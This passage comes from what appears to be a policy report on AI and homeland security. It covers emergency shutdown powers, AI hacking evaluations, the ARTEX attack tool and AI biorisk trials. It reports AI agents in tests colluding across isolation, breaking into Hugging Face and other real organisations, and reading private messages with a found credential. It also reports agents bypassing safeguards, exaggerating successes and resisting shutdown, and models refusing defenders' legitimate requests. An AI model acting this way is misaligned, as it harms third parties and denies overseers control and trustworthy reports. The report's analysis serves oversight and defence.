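The strength of all-hazards planning is that the same preparations help in different emergencies. The first two rows are nearly identical for all three causes, and they cover what matters most in the first days to people in cold houses or on ventilators. A county that can afford only one purchase should buy the generator, which will also be useful in the next flood.

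The work in the lower rows determines how long the outage lasts, and it requires different skills depending on the cause. Line crews can't stop a program that keeps sending bad commands. Jackson notes that firefighters clearly may cut the power to a burning building, but that cutting off a data centre suspected of running a harmful agent would be far more complicated. One data centre may serve many customers. Unless its operator has prepared a way to isolate a single customer, responders might have to disconnect a hospital's records along with the agent, or might not find the right machine in time.

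Jackson's own list therefore includes preparations specific to AI. He wants local emergency managers to know where risky systems are in use, to check their legal authority and to practise for AI incidents. He also says his paper does not argue against prevention. His work supports funding general resilience first, but not going without an AI plan.

### What DHS already does with AI

Civil-liberties groups argue that DHS breaks its own rules with the technology it has, so Congress should be slow to give it more. Besides CISA and FEMA, the department includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and the Secret Service, which use automated tools to find and identify people.

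In October 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued the State Department and DHS on behalf of three labour unions. The lawsuit alleged that the government used AI and other automated tools to monitor the social media of visa holders and lawful residents, and to punish views it disliked. The unions said this frightened their members into silence. These are one side's claims, but they explain the fear of AI surveillance. Officials once had too few staff to read everything, so they had to choose whom to watch, and software removes that limit.

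The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects to face recognition partly because a false match can put an innocent person in jail. It represented Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 after software wrongly matched his photograph to a video of a shoplifter. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a match alone, and must audit earlier cases.

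Two official audits from September 2023 support part of the groups' case. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined seven law-enforcement agencies in DHS and the Justice Department that used outside face-recognition services. The agencies had run about 60,000 searches without requiring staff training in the technology, and only three had specific policies to protect civil rights. DHS's inspector general found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had bought mobile-phone location data without the approved privacy assessments that the law requires.

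The audits show that agencies adopted powerful tools before they had rules for them. They do not show how many people were harmed, and they do not cover CISA's defence of networks or FEMA's disaster work. Congress could therefore give an AI task to CISA while barring ICE from its data. But the two agencies answer to the same secretary, and an engineer without secure immigration status might hesitate to report a dangerous AI system to any part of DHS.

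The same worry applies to Jackson's suggestion of a public reporting line for AI misbehaviour, modelled on the department's "See Something, Say Something" campaign against terrorism. He admits that the information the public sent to that campaign had limits. The new line should collect reports about AI systems, not about a neighbour's opinions or reading habits, and a body outside law enforcement would be better suited to run it.

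### What the powers after 2001 showed

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the September 2001 attacks. Section 215 of the act let investigators ask a secret court for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006, the NSA used it to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk, including who called whom and for how long. Most Americans learned of this only in 2013, from documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden.

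In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported on the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015, a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress had never authorized collection on that scale. Congress ended the programme the next month.

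Section 215 was originally set to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended it repeatedly before it lapsed in March 2020. In 2006, Congress also made permanent fourteen of the sixteen provisions that were due to expire. An expiry date did little while the public could not see how the government was using the power.

Jackson points out that many measures the government adopted in the years after 2001 proved useful against dangers unrelated to terrorism, and he counts the centres through which infrastructure companies share warnings among the models for AI. Unlike the telephone programme, which gave the state information about everyone, those centres gave information to companies. Advocates of early reporting should consider this difference when they design a channel for AI incidents, since a report on what a model did seldom needs its users' names or conversations.

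### Emergency powers over AI

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, his bill would create a federal AI department, suspend advanced development until regulators had set safety requirements, permanently ban superintelligence and threaten executives with decades in prison. His speech had no legal effect because only the president can declare such an emergency, as *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) notes. However, Sanders will have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January.

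The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that such language will make emergency rule seem ordinary. Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that state and federal officials may come to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. The Cato Institute's *No, Senator Sanders, There’s Not an AI National Emergency* adds that a false alarm now could lead people to ignore a real emergency later. It accepts that a real emergency could occur, such as a widespread cyberattack, and argues that the limits on government should be settled beforehand.

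A power to switch off AI services would be unusually open to abuse. Businesses, newspapers and political campaigns increasingly rely on a few companies' models. A president who could cut off a "dangerous" service at will could silence critics or ruin a company that had refused a government contract, and the evidence for the order might be classified.

AI could also give more power to the person giving the orders. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limits constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those limits. A government that once needed thousands of officials to search files or draft orders could need far fewer, leaving fewer people who might object. This argument probably goes too far for now, because arrests and raids still require people, but it is a good reason to be careful with powers that would outlast the crisis.

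Other writers think having no such power is more dangerous. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, point to tests in which advanced models deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown. A government that had ruled out any means of stopping a harmful system would have to improvise one, and improvised powers tend to have the fewest limits. The fear of abuse is therefore a better reason to define a narrow power in advance than to have none.

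### Many places at once, and an adversary that adapts

All-hazards planning depends heavily on help from neighbouring regions. Suppose ten regions have 100 repair crews each, and a regional outage takes 300 crews to fix in good time. If one region has an outage, it can borrow 200 crews from the other nine. If all ten have outages at once, they need 3,000 crews but have only 1,000, so none can lend any. Storms seldom hit every region in the same week, but a flaw in widely used software can cause outages in all of them at once.

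In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, even though a corrected update was ready within hours. There was no attacker in this case, and an attack that kept changing would be much harder to recover from.

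Attackers, unlike storms, can also study the response and plan around it. An intruder can read a county's published emergency plan, disable the backup radios first, send forged evacuation orders, and then wait until the power is back to strike again. Generic plans can fail against natural threats too, as a national plan written for influenza did against COVID-19. Agencies can make their plans less vulnerable to attackers by having a team play the attacker in exercises and by keeping backups that share no software with the main system. Both measures are still forms of resilience, but planners have to design them with an intelligent opponent in mind.

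General resilience is also hard to fund. Jackson recalls a worry from the years after 2001 that companies would underinvest in protection because a careless neighbour's failure could still harm them. AI incidents that spread through shared networks create the same problem, so voluntary resilience will probably fall short. Kapoor and Narayanan see a similar problem in government. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, which Washington does badly, while a restriction on a few AI companies needs only a signature. CISA now gives less priority to all-hazards work, so general resilience has no obvious federal champion.

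### What limits on agencies would leave to companies

If agencies are not allowed to watch for dangerous uses of AI, companies will do more of the watching. AI companies can monitor how customers use their models, close accounts and decide which conversations to pass to the police. The constitutional ban on unreasonable searches applies to the government but generally not to a private company acting on its own. Journalists also cannot use public-records laws to find out how a company chose which customers to report.

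A law that barred DHS from monitoring AI users directly, but let it buy the results from an AI company, would give those users little protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's long-term location records from a telephone company. The agencies in the inspector general's audit had bought location data from commercial suppliers instead.

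The September essay favours liability, which addresses part of this. A company that must pay for the harm its agents cause has a reason to control them, and a court can force it to disclose records. But a lawsuit begins after the harm, and the victim must first discover whose system caused it. The damages from a large enough disaster would also exceed what any company could pay. Limits on agencies should therefore come with duties on companies, so that users know what a company monitors, can appeal when it closes their account, and can find out when it gives their data to the state.

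### Safeguards the critics could accept

Congress might, for example, give a named official a narrow emergency power to order a cloud company to disconnect an AI system that is causing serious harm. Four safeguards would answer most of the critics' objections.

- **Published criteria.** The law would state what must have happened first, such as measurable damage to critical infrastructure and the operator's failure to stop the system. Frazier calls for objective triggers and for limits on how far and how long emergency powers reach. Officials could keep their evidence secret for a time but not the standard.
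- **A sunset clause.** Each order would lapse after a few days unless a court extended it, and the power itself would expire unless Congress renewed it. Pennsylvania limits a governor's emergency declaration to 21 days without the legislature's consent. The record of section 215 suggests adding that Congress may not renew the power until it has published how often officials used it and with what result.
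- **Warrants.** An order to disconnect a machine would not permit officials to read what its users had written. That would take a warrant, whether the data came by demand or by purchase. Emergencies need not wait, since federal intelligence law already lets the attorney general approve urgent surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days.
- **Independent audit.** The auditor would see every order and publish a summary. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the privacy board that had examined the telephone programme, which left it without a quorum, and in March DHS cut most of the staff of its civil-rights office. The GAO would be a safer choice because it answers to Congress.

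These rules would barely slow responders in the first hours. The main difficulty is that Congress must agree on a definition of serious harm before a crisis. Some civil-liberties groups may still oppose any shutdown power, and some security officials will want a broader one. Without a law, an official in a crisis would have to stretch an old statute written for another purpose, and the courts would decide only afterwards whether it covered AI.

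## What AI has added to cyberattacks and what AI agents have done without authorization

Laboratory tests and real incidents support different conclusions about whether the cyber threat from AI has already arrived and whether it favours attackers. In tests, the best models can now take over a well-protected network on their own, but in documented attacks people have mostly used cheaper models to exploit security mistakes that have been common for years. Several of the most serious unauthorized acts by AI agents began as tests that reached the real internet.

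### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Many of its tests are short puzzles in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. No model could solve any expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

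AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines, because a puzzle tests one skill and a real intruder has to complete many steps in sequence. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from first scouting the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The table includes two of AISI's other simulated networks, or "ranges".

| Range and date of results | Target | Result |
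|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Company network with weak security | Mythos Preview took it over in 3 of 10 attempts; no earlier model had done so |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | The same | A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Network with industrial equipment | The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts |
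| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol never did |

Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in April, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The improvement in May came from a newer version of the same model, so an agency that tests a model only once could miss a change of that size.

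The Last Ones was an easy target. The model started with access to the network, nobody was looking for intruders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks. But each attempt had a fixed computing budget, and the model was still making progress as it neared the limit.

AISI also estimates the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Starting from one hour, the length would reach 2.8 hours after a year at the slower rate and 5.9 hours at the faster one. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety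 firm, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months, which would give 4.3 hours.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. AISI's tests included only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so they could not measure the limit of its ability. Planners can conclude from these figures that a year-old assessment of AI hacking is probably wrong, but they can't predict when AI will gain a particular ability.

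### The hardened network

AISI built the Zero Energy range with the US security company SpecterOps in response to the complaint about easy targets. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which defends the country's networks, helped review the range's security design. The range took five months to build, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

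The designers had not deliberately left a route to the goal. The models had to run their own experiments and build some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. A typical run cost too little to deter a criminal gang. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

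AISI attached a long list of caveats:

- It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, responded to alarms.
- One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- An error in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.
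- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines.

The last difference could make a real network harder to attack, because a company may get better protection from its cloud provider, or easier, because it may have an old, forgotten server. The NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided.

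A separate test by the security firm Irregular suggests that the improvement isn't limited to AISI's ranges. Irregular gave models attack tasks against current commercial software and hardware, with no planted flaws. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy tasks, and from 15% to 30% on medium tasks.

Criminals can download an open model and remove its safeguards, even though they can't readily use a restricted model with its safeguards off. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that leading open models trail the best closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The seven-month figure comes from the simulated networks, where AISI has run fewer tests and is less confident in the result.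 Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model for espionage against about 30 organisations. People chose the targets, wrote prompts that disguised the purpose of the work and approved the main decisions. The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the remaining work, from searching for weaknesses to sorting stolen data. It broke into only a few of the targets, and its reports sometimes included successes that had not happened. Anthropic published little technical evidence, so outsiders could not check how independently the model had worked.

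A year later, attackers could work this way without a state's backing. In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, a free program that directs several AI agents to look for weaknesses in a network. The operator gives instructions, and the agents turn them into tasks and carry them out using whichever AI model the operator connects. The developer said he meant it for authorized testing. He withdrew it on 8 October after widespread abuse, but copies still circulate.

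The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The FBI also said the program lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and lets small groups run several campaigns at once. Attackers mostly connected it to Chinese models, which were capable and cheap and had no observable safeguards against such work. Stricter controls at American AI companies would therefore have done little to prevent most of these attacks.

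The confirmed damage is smaller than some headlines suggested. Attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They also compromised a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise. The FBI's statement, quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), mentions only attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers' systems, although several outlets reported that the compromise gave the attackers access to them. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* makes the same distinction and adds that the FBI's alert names no hospital or government department that ARTEX users had breached.

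Amazon recorded ARTEX agents on decoy systems in October and early November. In one campaign, the attackers stole access keys for commercial AI models and used them to run the search for more keys. Amazon could not verify the agents' reported successes elsewhere. Investigators who recover an agent's log should also treat its contents with caution, because some of Claude's reports in 2025 were exaggerated.

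### Attacks on governments in late 2026

Three governments or public bodies said in November that AI had played a part in attacks on them. The table draws on *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (WXXI News, 2026) and *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026).

| Target | Detected | Effect | Stated role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
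| European Commission | 22 October | Several applications shut down; most were back by 19 November | The Commission called it an AI-generated campaign |
| Canada's export-permit system | 25 November | Offline until 28 November | The activity "appears" to involve AI-enabled tools |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions | 26 November | Online pension and benefit services still down on 1 December; payments continued | Ministers inferred it from the attack's speed and nature |

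The Commission's case has the most specific evidence, because its cyber-response team reportedly found ARTEX in use (Help Net Security, *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack*, 2026). The British claim is harder to judge because the government has not said which agency made the assessment, or whether AI helped human attackers or acted alone. An attack's speed is weak evidence of AI by itself, since attackers used automated programs long before they had AI. Ministers may also find it easier to blame a new technology than a long-standing failure to secure their systems.

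The harm was limited. The UK department moved 600 extra staff to its telephone lines, and officials had found no evidence of stolen personal data by 1 December. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham said staff had followed a well-rehearsed plan when they took the services offline. In the same weeks, the US Treasury's financial crimes office took some systems offline after an intrusion, and Czechia did the same with its main citizen portals, but the reports do not attribute those attacks to AI.

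### Whether attacks have increased

It is much harder to show that AI has increased the total number of attacks. On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it gave no figure. It also said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Common weaknesses include default passwords, leaked credentials and badly configured systems.

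The NCSC's annual count covers the year to August 2026, so it ends just before the rise. The agency received 1,831 reports, of which 337 required its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. It had counted 204 nationally significant incidents the year before. The drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI had already set off a wave of major attacks by last summer, but it does not prove that the danger has declined, because a few large campaigns can dominate such a count and the agency may classify cases differently from year to year.

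Counts of attack tools have similar limits. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the security firm Infrawatch found 8,105 machines running ARTEX or similar programs. Companies also use such programs to test their own networks, so the number of criminals among the users is unknown.

NCSC head Richard Horne warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. He blamed old vulnerabilities that attackers can now find and exploit at much greater scale. On the evidence so far, AI has made attacks faster and cheaper and has enabled less skilled people to carry them out. Its effect on total losses is still unknown.

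### What AI agents have done without authorization

In the best-known case, agents taking part in an OpenAI cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, which could lead them to attack Hugging Face without any wish to harm it.

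Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it. An investigator who took up the case in that time would have had good reason to look for human criminals.

Anthropic's disclosures show how long such acts can go unnoticed. On 30 July it said that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Malicious software that one model published ran on 15 outside systems. In September the company disclosed a fourth hacking incident. It has also disclosed cases that had little to do with hacking, including the false tip to police and an incident involving visa applications. An AI incident may therefore reach a public office as ordinary paperwork.

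Incidents involving AI agents have also affected governments. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent gained unauthorized access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Notice came 84 days later, on 10 September. In the United States, OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported.

| Case | First unauthorized act | Later event | Days between |
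|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face went public on 16 July | 5 |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July | 9 |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Notice came on 10 September | 84 |
| Anthropic's three outside organisations | April | Anthropic went public on 30 July | 91 to 120 |

The delays are not strictly comparable, because officials may learn of an incident before the public does. Even so, nine days is far too long for an emergency that develops within hours. Hugging Face had its own security staff to notice the attack. A small clinic or town office might have missed it and then depended on the developer to find the problem and warn them.

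AISI, a government laboratory, also saw AI agents act without authorization, as the companies had. In July it ran a cyber exercise 122 times with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and recorded 19 distinct unsanctioned actions. Some were attacks on real people and organisations, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. OpenAI says its model was responsible for two of the 19, which leaves 17 for Mythos 5. One run could include several actions, so these figures do not give a failure rate per run.

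AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems as off limits. But it had also given them live internet access, to match a human attacker's conditions, and switched off some of the models' safeguards. AISI knew of no real-world harm. It later helped remove what an agent had left on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and notify the affected users. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI is adding live monitoring and restricting internet access, so that containment no longer depends on a model staying within its limits.

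Newer models still overstep their limits. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, during an AISI evaluation, GPT-6 Astra attempted supply-chain attacks against simulated open-source maintainers. Such attacks reach victims through software they trust.

Socket reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in a different simulation, receiving 34 serious flags for misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, while Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra used a credential it had found to read private messages, and in another it bypassed a safeguard on a live system. An agency that buys such a model for office work could reasonably find the lower rate reassuring, but a model that performs thousands of tasks a day could still be flagged for serious misbehaviour daily.

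### What defenders have gained

Defenders were already using AI to find and repair software flaws before the current models existed. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated repair systems. The entrants found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and wrote patches for 11 of them.

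In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser within two weeks, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, shipped most of the fixes in the next version. Browsers update themselves, so the fixes protected people who had never heard of the project. The model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic had it try several hundred times to turn the Firefox flaws into working attacks, and it succeeded twice. In a similar test published that April, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Any advantage defenders had from a model that could find flaws but rarely exploit them lasted only a few months.

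Repairs have also lagged behind discoveries. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it said that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Maintainers have had months to patch more since then, but the Treasury's clearinghouse has published no count of repairs. The number of patches users have installed matters most for public safety, but it is even harder to find.

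Many security workers found that AI models refused their legitimate requests because developers were trying to block attackers. In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Vetting keeps the model from most criminals, but it also delays defenders, while the attackers using ARTEX did not have to wait for approval. A county hospital is also less likely to apply than a bank.

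ARTEX generates noisy traffic that can trigger alerts, which gives defenders one advantage that the simulated networks leave out. The NCSC recommends limiting how many requests an account can make and setting up decoys that no legitimate user would touch. A decoy gives early warning and uses up the agent's time and budget. These measures work against a cheap attack by making it more expensive to run, but they depend on someone acting on the alert within hours, including at night, and many small public bodies have nobody to do that.

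AI helps defenders most where one company controls the software and can update every copy, as with a browser or a cloud service. It helps attackers most where thousands of separate owners must each fix their own machines, as is the case for much of the infrastructure that homeland security agencies worry about, including hospitals, water utilities and local government.

### What each position can fairly claim

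The real attacks give the strongest support to hardening. The attackers used familiar weaknesses, so closing them would have stopped many of the attacks whether or not AI was involved. But even CISA's three-day deadline appears too slow for the worst cases, since the NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws in internet-facing systems within hours. Zero Energy suggests that a hardened network may still be compromised if no one is monitoring it.

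The case for early testing is stronger than it was in the spring. AISI's April results came four months before the first known misuse of ARTEX, and its December results are a similarly early warning of what open models may do in 2027. An agency that had acted on the April results could have closed exposed systems before the autumn. But testing before release would not have stopped attackers who used Chinese models, and the tests themselves led to several break-ins, so more testing should come with better containment. The 84 days in the Medicare case are the clearest argument for faster reporting.

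The most useful lesson for crisis planners comes from the attack on Hugging Face. At first, nobody outside OpenAI could have known that the attacker was an AI system under test, so a plan that assigns a lead agency only once the cause is known would not have helped in the first week. The cases do not yet show that governments need to shut down AI services in an emergency. OpenAI contained its own agents once it had identified them, and ordinary cyber plans were enough for the governments attacked in the autumn.

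Those plans are also the best evidence for general resilience. British pensioners received their money while the website was down because the payments did not depend on it, and extra telephone staff would have helped just as much after a fire in a data centre. The case for general resilience is weaker when many governments are attacked at once. Several were dealing with intrusions in the same week of November. Canada did not link its case to the British or European ones, but the governments' specialists could hardly have helped one another if the attacks had been worse.

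## What AI adds to the threat of biological and chemical attack

AI greatly helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer, but it is much less clear whether it helps them in a laboratory, where an attacker would have to make the weapon. The only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and found no significant benefit, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of newer models. Agencies also have no known AI-assisted biological attack to learn from, so they must rely on experiments and developers' reports about their own products.

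### What DHS told the President in 2024

President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked DHS to assess how AI could affect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office wrote the 24-page report with help from AI companies, academics, outside testers and the Department of Energy, according to MeriTalk. The White House received it in April 2024, and DHS released it that June.

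DHS warned that wide access to AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by helping hostile people plan and carry out biological and chemical attacks (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team*, 2024). But some chemical and biological models at the time failed often and invented facts (Axios, *DHS*, 2024). DHS also saw defensive uses for AI, such as spotting signs of an attack early or tracing an agent to its source.

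FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* lists the weaknesses in oversight that worried DHS. No overarching law covered AI research, each company took its own approach to safety, and the rules on biological and chemical security had known gaps. One gap opened in July 2023, when Congress let the federal programme for securing high-risk chemical plants lapse. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the DHS office, told FedScoop that developers wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

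None of the recommendations was binding. Defense One (2024) reported that the office planned to pursue them through existing federal coordination groups. The table shows what happened to the main ones.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A standard framework for testing models before release and reporting hazards afterwards | Partly carried out by other agencies, on a voluntary basis; the benchmark in the June 2026 order covers only cyber operations |
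| Standard test questions, with thresholds for unacceptably dangerous answers | Overtaken, because the leading developers set their own thresholds |
| Information sharing through DHS's AI safety board | Dropped when the board's memberships ended in January 2025 |
| Regular sharing of AI-related weapons threats with states and localities | Hard to check from outside |
| Protection of model weights from theft | Left mostly to developers |
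| Customer checks for high-risk tools and services | Partly carried out, through new federal rules on ordering synthetic DNA that Homeland Security News Wire lists |

Trump has since revoked the order behind the report, and the office that wrote it may not survive. The surviving work belongs to other agencies or to the developers, so it is hard to name an official responsible for the whole list.

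The report also left open how much AI adds to the threat. A health department that hears only that AI "lowers barriers" cannot know whether to expect twice as many attempted attacks or 1% more. Researchers have since tried to measure the effect.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet.

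Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks without human guidance. Together the tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic code, and they used a virus that does not cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The most notable difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, this difference in success rates was statistically significant.

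Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 beginners would succeed at a task with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 28 would succeed with AI. But the evidence is consistent with anything from 15, which would mean AI hinders more people than it helps, to 52, which would be more than double the number who succeed without it.

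The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate benefit. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but the actual rate was about a third of that. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completion, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about 36% of the time. The null result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference. It is better evidence against the most alarming claims about those models, since a fivefold benefit on a typical task lies far outside the interval.

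The result still surprised many specialists. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), says several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the result.

A later trial could raise those estimates again, but greater laboratory success doesn't translate directly into more attacks. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold benefit in a future trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attack also requires a motive, and people who have one rarely have the expertise and resources as well, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* The fear is that AI will narrow that gap.

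The trial also differed from a real plot. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials in secret, and the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. All of this made their work easier than an attacker's. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker could take a year.

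### Why AI does better on paper

Tests that people take at a computer show a much larger effect. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

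This study had far fewer participants than the laboratory trial, and a few of them found some of the questions online. Still, the effect is large. Earlier studies of attack planning, including one that OpenAI ran with GPT-4 and 100 participants, found that AI gave no significant advantage over the internet, according to the review in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

Written tests of AI models use clear questions, usually from experts, whereas a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately and recognise a bad answer. Even at a computer, beginners using AI do worse than the models do alone. On one test of virology problem-solving, experts averaged 22%, beginners with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

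Manual skill probably explains some of the gap too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a study of Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience, defines real uplift as AI raising a beginner's practical skills to competence, which a written test cannot measure. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements.

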